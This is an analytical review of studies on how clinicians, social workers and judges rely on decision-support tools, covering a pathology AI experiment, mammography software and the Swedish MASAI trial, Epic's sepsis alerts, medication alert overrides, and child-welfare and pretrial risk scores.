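Newer tools often give an answer rather than a mark. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested one of these with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative, which may lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

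The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an estimate from an AI system. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI system was real, and its errors were not simulated. About half of its estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

The AI improved the experts' estimates on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. They were right to switch 29 times and wrong 38 times.

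The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but when it moved them across the 25% line, it made more decisions wrong than it corrected. For example, moving from 80% to 65% when the truth is 60% removes a large error but doesn't change the decision, because both estimates are above the line. If the truth is 20%, moving from 22% to 28% adds only a small error but makes the decision wrong. A hospital that judged the tool by average error alone would miss this harm to decisions.

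Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 judgements. They take its agreement with earlier studies in other medical fields, which found between 6% and 11%, as a sign that the bias is robust. But the 560 judgements include those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong alone, and this kind of error could not occur in either case. The rate therefore depends heavily on how often the tool errs. If one tool made twice as many mistakes as another, their rates would differ even if their users were equally gullible, so similar rates across different tools may be a coincidence. For the same reason, the 7% can't be compared with the results of Johnson's experiment with imaginary creatures, where people gave up more than half of their correct diagnoses when the AI contradicted them.

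Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without the AI. Experts are not perfectly consistent, and if their first estimate is near 25%, their second can easily fall on the other side of that threshold two weeks later. In the British mammography trial, readers changed about 28% of their recall decisions between two readings, though one of the readings included the software. The pathology experiment had no group that judged the images twice without help, so it is unknown how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

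### Anchoring on the AI's number

Rosbach and colleagues also measured *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have seen. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's first estimate and the AI's, and found weights of 0.55 for the expert's and 0.44 for the AI's. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would typically end up near 30%.

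Giving advice nearly equal weight can be reasonable, because splitting the difference is roughly the best policy when an adviser is independent and about as accurate as oneself. The researchers cite evidence that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards the advice, which is too little. The experts could not tell good advice from bad with much precision. They moved less when the AI's estimate was worse than their own, but they still moved towards it.

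Under the countdown, the experts moved 54% of the way towards the AI on the researchers' measure, up from 48% without it. There were 19 harmful changes in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made these errors more severe, because the average error in such cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. With 19 cases in each condition and errors that vary this much, that difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown on each image is also a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the samples still waiting.

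More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Estimated reliance differed by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 between those with under 5 years of experience and those with over 15, although only two participants were in the least experienced group. A 2005 study the researchers cite likewise found that less experienced doctors were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a computer disagreed. This need not conflict with the suspicion that able mammography readers lose the most, because experts who defer less often may still give up more correct judgements. Experience also led people to make less use of good advice, a loss not included in a count of automation bias.

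The best summary of the evidence on other kinds of medical decision support is a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera. According to Rosbach and colleagues, it found that wrong advice made a wrong clinical decision 26% more likely. It included studies of heart traces and drug administration, so the effect is not limited to reading images.

### The laboratory and the clinic

In all these medical tests, the readers knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. If they recalled a healthy woman in a study, it caused her no anxiety and took up no clinic appointment. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that their experts may have been less diligent than in routine work, partly because the images came without clinical background. However, being watched may make readers more diligent.

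Half of Alberdi's cases were cancers, while screening finds cancer in about seven of every 1,000 women. If a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall were equally harmful, signal detection theory would put the best cutoff for recall, expressed as a likelihood ratio, about 140 times higher in screening than in the test set. Readers surely don't adjust their cutoff that much for a test set, but they do seem to adjust it. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which the proportion of diseased cases influenced how radiologists judged lung images, and another in which mammography readers' accuracy in a test was only weakly related to their accuracy in the clinic.

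*The "laboratory" effect (2008)* compares radiologists' performance in the clinic and the laboratory. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had judged in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, they had done better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. The second finding matters for the claim about the best mammography readers, because a test that exaggerates the differences between readers could also exaggerate how differently a tool affects them.

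Soh, Lee and colleagues reported more reassuring results in *Screening Mammography* (2013). They gave ten expert readers 200 of their own past cases each and compared the new decisions with the old ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was about 0.7, not far below the 0.77 for other readers who judged the same images twice under identical conditions. Readers tended to do better in the test than in the clinic, and the researchers think a higher rate of cancer detection may be part of the reason.

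That improvement may come from how Soh and colleagues chose the cases. They aimed to include ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed the clinic's detection rate at about 50%. A reader who performed at their normal level on a second look would almost automatically beat that rate. Soh and colleagues, in turn, object to earlier studies in which readers did better in the clinic. In one, the clinic readers had computer-aided detection and the test readers did not. In another, the clinic readers had ultrasound and magnified images. So it remains unclear whether a test makes professionals look better or worse than they are.

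None of these comparisons measured how much readers relied on software in the two settings. A hospital can't deliberately make its software miss cancers, and waiting for it to fail would take a long time. In the British trial, the software failed to correctly mark 10% of cancers found at screening and 25% of all cancers. Suppose it fails at a rate in that range, and that each failure makes readers more likely to miss the cancer by about 18 percentage points, which assumes that the software caused the whole difference in Alberdi's study. Among 10,000 women, about 70 would have cancer, and the software's failures would lead a reader to miss one to three more of them. To detect a loss that small, a clinic would have to follow tens of thousands of women and separate the loss from the gain in cancers that the software helped readers find.

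## Pre-configured tools in hospitals

Researchers have studied mammography software in clinical use by comparing patients before and after a hospital installed it, and by randomly assigning patients to be examined with or without it. The evidence on sepsis warnings and medication alerts comes mostly from hospital records, which show how often alerts were right or how often doctors dismissed them.

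In ordinary use, doctors can reject the output of these tools but can't move the threshold.

| Tool | Who sets the threshold | What the doctor sees | What the doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older mammography software | The manufacturer, or a clinic choosing from a few options | Marks on the X-ray | Whether to recall the woman |
| AI in a Swedish screening trial | The manufacturer and the researchers | A risk score, plus marks on higher-scoring X-rays | Whether to recall the woman |
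| Epic's sepsis warning | The health system | An alert when a patient's score passes the threshold | Whether to test or treat |
| Medication alerts | A drug-database company and the hospital | A warning while prescribing | Whether to override it, sometimes with a reason or a password |

### Older mammography software in American clinics

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of computer-aided detection in American clinics. They analysed 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 sites between 1998 and 2002, when seven of the sites introduced the software, according to NEJM Clinician. Specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so for every 1,000 healthy women, radiologists sent about 30 more for further tests. Biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*. Sensitivity did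 not rise significantly, and Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* notes that Fenton's team called for larger studies to judge the benefits more precisely.

If the software at Fenton's sites placed about two marks on every case, as ImageChecker did, radiologists there saw about 2,000 marks for every 1,000 women, five or six of whom had cancer. They must have dismissed nearly all of these marks, as the laboratory experiments predict. But acting on just 15 in every 1,000 marks would have been enough to produce the 30 additional recalls per 1,000 women, so people can dismiss almost every false alarm and still do harm by acting on the rest.

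Fenton's radiologists responded to false alarms more like the Pittsburgh writers, who made correct text worse when Word marked it, than like Alberdi's readers. However, a before-and-after comparison can't show that the software's marks on the mammograms caused the extra recalls. Some radiologists may have been more cautious while they learned a new system.

Other researchers disagreed with Fenton. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Gromet. Single readers who used the software had higher sensitivity than those who didn't, and recalled only slightly more women.

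Lehman, Wellman and Buist's *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015) examined computer-aided detection software after it had become routine. The study used more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that the study found a specificity of 91.6% with the software and 91.4% without it, and a sensitivity of 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it.

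The extra false alarms in Fenton's study do not appear in these later figures. Radiologists may have learned to disregard the marks, or the software may have improved. The slightly lower sensitivity is what we would expect if radiologists took the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was wrong, but the difference is small, and radiologists were not randomly assigned to use the software.

Even a randomised comparison of average sensitivity would combine any gain on the cancers the software marks with any loss on those it misses. Suppose the software marks 80% of cancers and makes radiologists one percentage point more likely to find them, but 14 points less likely to find the other 20%. Average sensitivity then falls by two points, as in Lehman's figures. Software that had no effect on anyone could give much the same result if the radiologists who used it were already slightly less accurate.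 To separate the tool's accuracy from its users' reliance, researchers would need to know which cancers the software had marked and how the same radiologists would have read them alone.

### A score that decides how many radiologists look

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a newer kind of tool in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned the X-rays of 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a procedure built around Transpara, an AI system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

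In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one. The second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, as is normal in that region. The researchers had Transpara mark suspicious areas only on examinations that scored 8 or more, to limit distraction and false alarms. They flagged roughly the top 1% as "extra high risk" and told radiologists to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false.

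Radiologists saw the score in their worklist and on the screen. They first read the X-ray without the marks, then switched them on. They chose whom to recall, but the score had already determined who would get a second reader.

The table shows what happened to women in the AI group in the trial's first safety analysis.

| | Scores 1–7 | Scores 8–9 | Score 10, not extra high | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
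| Radiologists who read the X-ray | One | One | Two | Two |
| Marks available | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Women | 30,464 | 6,351 | 2,385 | 490 |
| Cancers found at screening | 6 | 30 | 72 | 136 |
| Examinations per cancer found | About 5,000 | 212 | 33 | 3.6 |

Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to exploit the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to recall fewer low-scoring women, knowing that cancer was rare among them, and to miss fewer cancers among high-scoring women, knowing that it was common there. Radiologists following signal detection theory would shift their cutoff in this way. Judging by the cancers found, the odds of cancer were about 400 times higher at a score of 10 than at scores of 1 to 7, so a rational radiologist would need about 400 times as much evidence to recall a low-scoring woman.

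That policy works well if the score is right. But if a woman with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist sees her X-ray, and that radiologist sees no marks on it and has good reason to expect nothing wrong. The tool's error reduces both the number of people looking and how suspicious they are, which an experiment with a single user and a spelling checker can't reproduce.

The distribution of scores can also shift without anyone changing the threshold. The calibration was meant to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% in the full trial scored 10, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. As a result, about 1,500 fewer women had a second reader than expected from the calibration.

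Software updates have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which was used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. But with either version, only about 45% of *interval cancers*, those found between a clear screening and the next one, scored 10. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read each of the rest.

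### What MASAI found

Hernström and colleagues report cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds data on cancers that appeared afterwards.

| | AI procedure | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
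| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI procedure found 29% more cancers at screening with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms, a much better record than the older software's. The same 16 radiologists read X-rays from both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group, so differences between radiologists probably don't explain the result.

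The fall in interval cancers is less certain. Announcements such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented it as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance (p = .41). The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so the result just met their standard. This suggests that halving the readings probably did not do serious harm, but it does not show that AI prevented interval cancers.

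The share of cancers caught at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase (p = .031). But the AI group also had more cancers overall, 420 against 355 including interval cancers, although the groups were almost equal in size. Chance aside, the extra 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have come to light later, or never. Finding them raises sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers. Earlier detection of dangerous cancers is a reasonable explanation, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and there was no rise in low-grade tumours that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are the most likely to be harmless.

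### Did the radiologists rely on the AI?

Radiologists were instructed to recall women whom the AI flagged as extra high risk, but they recalled only 39% of them. They evidently still took the flag seriously. In the safety analysis, at least 28% of the flagged women had cancer, so the flag was right far more often than a mark from the older software.

Lång and colleagues concluded that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because false alarms had not increased. This is evidence that radiologists were not recalling more healthy women because the AI marked them, but it doesn't show whether they missed cancers because the AI gave them low scores. The interval cancer results are more relevant to missed cancers, and they are reassuring about the procedure as a whole. But the overall results could hide harm if the AI helped radiologists find some cancers and made them overlook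 others, just as a small gain across many readers may have hidden a loss in the British trial.

MASAI changed the marks, the visible scores, the number of readers and the instruction to recall all at once, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the AI's accuracy and how much from the way radiologists used it. A third group in which the AI chose the number of readers but radiologists could not see its scores would help to separate the two. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to this design. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each X-ray without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a preset limit, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. Because the radiologists could not see whether the AI had flagged a case, the lack of a flag could not reassure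 them at the first reading.

MASAI's radiologists may have come to rely on the AI more as the trial went on. With AI, they found 20% more cancers among the first 80,000 women, who were included in the safety analysis, and 29% more in the full trial. The difference between the two sets of counts implies an increase of about 57% among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more after seeing it proved right. However, the last part of the trial included only about 150 cancers, so chance could explain the change. Greater trust could also become harmful later, and Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results might themselves lead to overreliance.

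The trial provides little evidence on whether skill matters, because most of the radiologists were experienced and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone in the AI group. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A region with less experienced staff or a different version of the software might not get the same results with the same threshold.

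### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The software calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold set by the health system, an alert prompts staff to consider treatment. For the model's second version, Epic recommended a threshold of 25 out of 100 for initial evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

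*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means it would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it about 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported better results. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation), one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

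*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that earlier research on admitted patients found a sensitivity of 33% at the standard alerting thresholds, and that only 12% of alerts were correct. If 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, these figures mean that the tool would flag nearly one patient in five. About 23 of those flagged would have sepsis and about 170 would not, and the tool would miss the other 47 patients with sepsis.

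Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The researchers compared the health systems at the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one, which was not necessarily the threshold in use. The case numbers below are calculated from their results.

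| Per 1,000 visits | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| False alarms | About 165 | About 110 | About 60 | About 40 |
| Patients with an alert for each true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The second version was clearly better than the first. When both caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. But the same threshold would perform differently in different hospitals. A threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at the other three. A vendor could not have chosen a single threshold that gave all four the same balance of misses and false alarms.

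In Michigan, staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. That figure counts each patient once, although the software may produce dozens of scores during a visit. With the same software and threshold, if every score above the threshold counts as an alert, and an alert is correct only when sepsis begins within the next 12 hours, there are 35 alerts for each correct one. With a four-hour limit, there are 69. The first figure suits a manager who wants to know how many patients need extra attention, but a nurse who sees each repeated alert will learn how reliable they are from a rate closer to the other two.

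Wong and colleagues suggest suppressing further alerts for eight hours after each one. This reduces interruptions but, as they point out, doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Because so few alerts are correct, the laboratory findings predict that staff will dismiss most of them, often rightly. The findings also suggest caution about relying on the absence of an alert. In Michigan, 98% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis, compared with 96% of all patients in the analysis. At that threshold, the absence of an alert only halves the odds of sepsis, so it should hardly change a doctor's mind about a patient who looks ill.

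The lack of an alert meant even less for patients who arrived with sepsis. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. The threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

### When the response changes the record

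The sepsis studies measured alerts but not how staff responded to them. Their definition of sepsis also makes it hard to separate the tool's accuracy from the staff's response. To count as a case, a patient needed signs of organ failure and suspected infection, which the researchers identified from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert leads a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a case, which makes the tool look more accurate.

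The opposite error does not appear in the records. Suppose the tool raises no alert for a patient with sepsis, the doctor is reassured, and nobody orders antibiotics. The records then show a patient without sepsis and a tool that was correctly silent. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of sepsis leaves out untreated cases. These cases matter most for studying reliance on the tool's silence.

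The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals switched to the second version, which suggests that the new alerts did not greatly change how often doctors ordered these tests and treatments. But all four health systems had already been using the first version's alerts, so this comparison can't show the effect of either version relative to no alerts.

The switch was also close to a natural experiment on thresholds and reliance, because the hospitals replaced one model with a more accurate one and left their other procedures unchanged. If people respond to alerts as they did in the laboratory, staff should have followed the new alerts more often and faster. Researchers could have tested this by using records from before and after the switch to compare how soon staff examined or treated patients following an alert.

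### Medication alerts

Medication alerts leave a clearer record of what doctors did. When a doctor enters a prescription that might be dangerous, for example because it interacts with another drug, the software displays an alert. The doctor can change the prescription or *override* the alert and continue.

A hospital usually buys the rules behind its alerts and decides how to display the alerts. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, for example, describes a hospital in Jeddah whose alerts came from a commercial drug database and had four severity levels. Doctors had to give a reason for overriding the most serious ones. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a Japanese hospital where the software required a password to override an alert, in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*.

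Doctors override most alerts. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% in the 23 studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Doctors often override even serious warnings. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that doctors at a Belgian hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions over two years. *Universal Patient Identifier and Interoperability for Detection of Serious Drug Interactions* reports an override rate of 73.5% for 242,646 serious interaction alerts.

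Frequent overrides resemble the "cry wolf" effect, but a doctor who overrides an alert hasn't always ignored it. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%). If they did so, the alert worked, even though it counts as a failure in the statistics. But some doctors may have clicked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

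Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In the review of 23 studies, the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened out unimportant alerts. Doctors and other prescribers there accepted 40% of alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 people with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of them appropriate, but some of the others exposed patients to serious risks, including heart damage and dangerously low blood pressure.

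The higher acceptance rate at the Harvard practices fits the laboratory finding that people comply more when more of the alerts are right. But those practices also differed from the Belgian and Saudi hospitals in their patients, staff and software. A more convincing test would be to change the alert setting within one hospital and compare doctors' responses before and after. This would be the closest real-world equivalent of the threshold experiments.

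Such a study would need to distinguish changes in how doctors respond to alerts from changes in which alerts they see. In the Belgian data, one rule, a warning against combining a certain type of blood thinner with another, produced 16,859 of the 38,409 alerts, and doctors overrode 92.4% of these. Switching off that rule would have raised the overall acceptance rate from 11.8% to 15.0%, even if doctors had responded to the remaining alerts exactly as before. The hospital might then have wrongly concluded that doctors paid more attention because they saw fewer alerts.

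To find out whether doctors' behaviour had changed, researchers would have to compare responses to the remaining alerts before and after the change. A higher acceptance rate afterwards would support the prediction that removing false alarms restores compliance. Researchers would also have to check the prescriptions that no longer triggered a warning, because override records include only cases where an alert appeared. Those records would miss a doctor who took the absence of a warning to mean that a dangerous combination was safe.

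## Pre-configured tools in policing, courts and child welfare

Hospital records seldom show how staff respond to a tool's mistakes, because it is hard to work out afterwards what the tool should have displayed. Records from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, do show this. Call workers there decide whether to send an investigator to a family that someone has reported, and from August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. A software fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

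### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Two models estimated how likely the county was to remove each child from home, and how likely someone was to report the child again. The screen showed only the highest score for any child in the report. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the report also carried the label "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who wanted to close it without an investigation needed a supervisor's approval.

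The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded both calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
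| Should have the "mandatory" label, before the tool arrived | 58% |
| Should have the label, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Label displayed, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Label displayed only because of a wrong score | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other displayed scores of 11–15 | About 30% |

The tool changed workers' decisions. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more of the high-risk ones. They still overruled the "mandatory" label a third of the time, and more often when the label was a mistake.

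Child welfare workers handled scores that were too low better than scores that were too high. Among families who should have had the label, the chance of an investigation was about the same whatever score workers saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. But except at the top of the scale, workers investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families for whom the same score was correct. Mammography readers showed roughly the reverse pattern: they easily dismissed false marks but may have trusted the absence of a mark.

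The workers' suspicions about low scores were also well founded. When they investigated families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county accepted more than half for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons the workers succeeded. The workers had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. It is unknown whether people who train with the score from their first day would do as well.

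The study compares workers' decisions with the tool's recalculated score, which is also only an estimate. It therefore shows that people can make up for missing data, which is easier than recognising when a working model has misjudged a family. Some scores also differed because the records changed after the call, for example when the county identified a different adult as the perpetrator. An investigation can lead to such changes, so the decisions may have caused some of their agreement with the recalculated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault.

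The 57% does not measure overreliance either. Most errors were small, so many of the wrongly labelled families probably belonged just below the cut-off, and workers would often have investigated them anyway.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county, with 4,681 cases. For a random share of reported families, teams of about five social workers could look up a score from 1 to 20. Looking at it was optional, and no score made an investigation mandatory. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although teams investigated the same share of families with or without it and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it.

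Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score saved them some of the work of reconstructing a family's history and let them pay more attention to recent changes. If so, a tool can improve decisions without people following it, and a study that measured only how often people agreed with the score would show no effect. Grimon and Mills also estimate that forcing teams to investigate every family above a cut-off score would have given worse results, though they could only simulate that rule.

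### How a cut-off turns a score into a label

People chose both Allegheny's cut-off of 18 and the rule that a report gets the score of its highest-scoring child, which gives larger families more chances to reach the cut-off. Courts use similar cut-offs. The American Constitution Society (2018) describes tools that add up points for a defendant and label the defendant "high risk" if the total exceeds a set number. The jurisdiction then attaches a recommended action to each label, such as release for everyone labeled low or moderate risk.

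Suppose a tool correctly estimates the chance that each of 1,000 defendants will miss court or commit a crime if released. The chance is 10% for 300 of them, 20% for another 300, 30% for 200, 50% for 150 and 70% for the last 50. If all were released, on average 260 would miss court or commit a crime.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | People with the label | Would miss court or offend | Would do neither | Would miss court or offend, but have no label |
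|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 400 | 170 | 230 | 90 |
| 50% | 200 | 110 | 90 | 150 |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 15 | 225 |

The estimates are the same in all three rows, but a judge would receive eight times as many "high risk" warnings at the lowest cut-off as at the highest. A judge who sees only the label can't tell a 30% risk from a 70% one. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of cut-off normative rather than empirical. Data can show how many harmless people a court would have to detain to prevent one offence, but deciding how many is acceptable is a value judgement.

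Recommendations attached to a score can change decisions even when the score stays the same. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and only later added recommendations, so researchers could study the two separately. The economist Albright found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Since the judges already had the information, Albright suggests the advice worked by reducing their liability. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can cite it if the person is later rearrested.

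The boundaries between risk categories may affect decisions even though two people on either side of one can have almost the same risk. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, cite research from Broward County, Florida, where judges penalised Black defendants more harshly than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied child-welfare discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. People may therefore create their own rough categories even when a tool gives them a finer scale.

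### What judges did with pretrial scores

In 2011, Kentucky made judges consider a risk assessment in every decision about whether to release a defendant before trial. According to *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), the tool recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only to about 35%. The law professor Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study, reported by The Intercept (2020), that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

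Judges in other places have also departed from the advice mostly by detaining people whose release the tool recommended. One possible reason is that judges, unlike writers with a spelling checker, see the tool's misses but not its false alarms. If a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake becomes public, but nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned to court without trouble. Experience will therefore tend to make judges distrust low scores.

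*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) summarises Albright's 2019 analysis of Kentucky, which found that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more, which also widened the racial gap. Stevenson's study of the same reform, however, found no effect on racial disparities.

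None of these studies randomly assigned cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first field experiment to do so. A judge received risk scores and a recommendation for a random selection of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time when it was available. Among 1,891 cases, the rates of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing people did not differ significantly between cases with and without the recommendation. The 70% overstates the tool's influence, because a judge would make many of the same decisions without it. Grimon and Mills point out that the experiment evaluated only one judge.

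Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues in which some of the 62 judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Both these judges and those who did worse than the algorithm used information beyond its score. The better judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, and using this information improved their decisions. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

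A record in which the judge cites a high score does not prove that the score changed the judge's mind. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American courts, concludes that they invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

### Volunteers with similar scores

In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, 554 online volunteers made the kind of predictions judges make, but without a judge's responsibility. Each volunteer read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to miss court or be rearrested. Half of the task's possible pay, up to $2, depended on accuracy. One group also saw estimates from a risk tool that Green and Chen had built to resemble those in use.

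| | Volunteers without the tool | Volunteers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Harmless defendants rated a likely risk | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

On average, the volunteers' estimates moved 61% of the way from what people predicted without the tool towards the tool's figure. This made their predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the tool's alone. Their opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse those predictions tended to be.

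When the tool's estimate was higher than the unaided one, it influenced predictions about Black defendants 26% more strongly than predictions about white defendants. Predictions rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant. Volunteers also went above the tool's estimate more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%).

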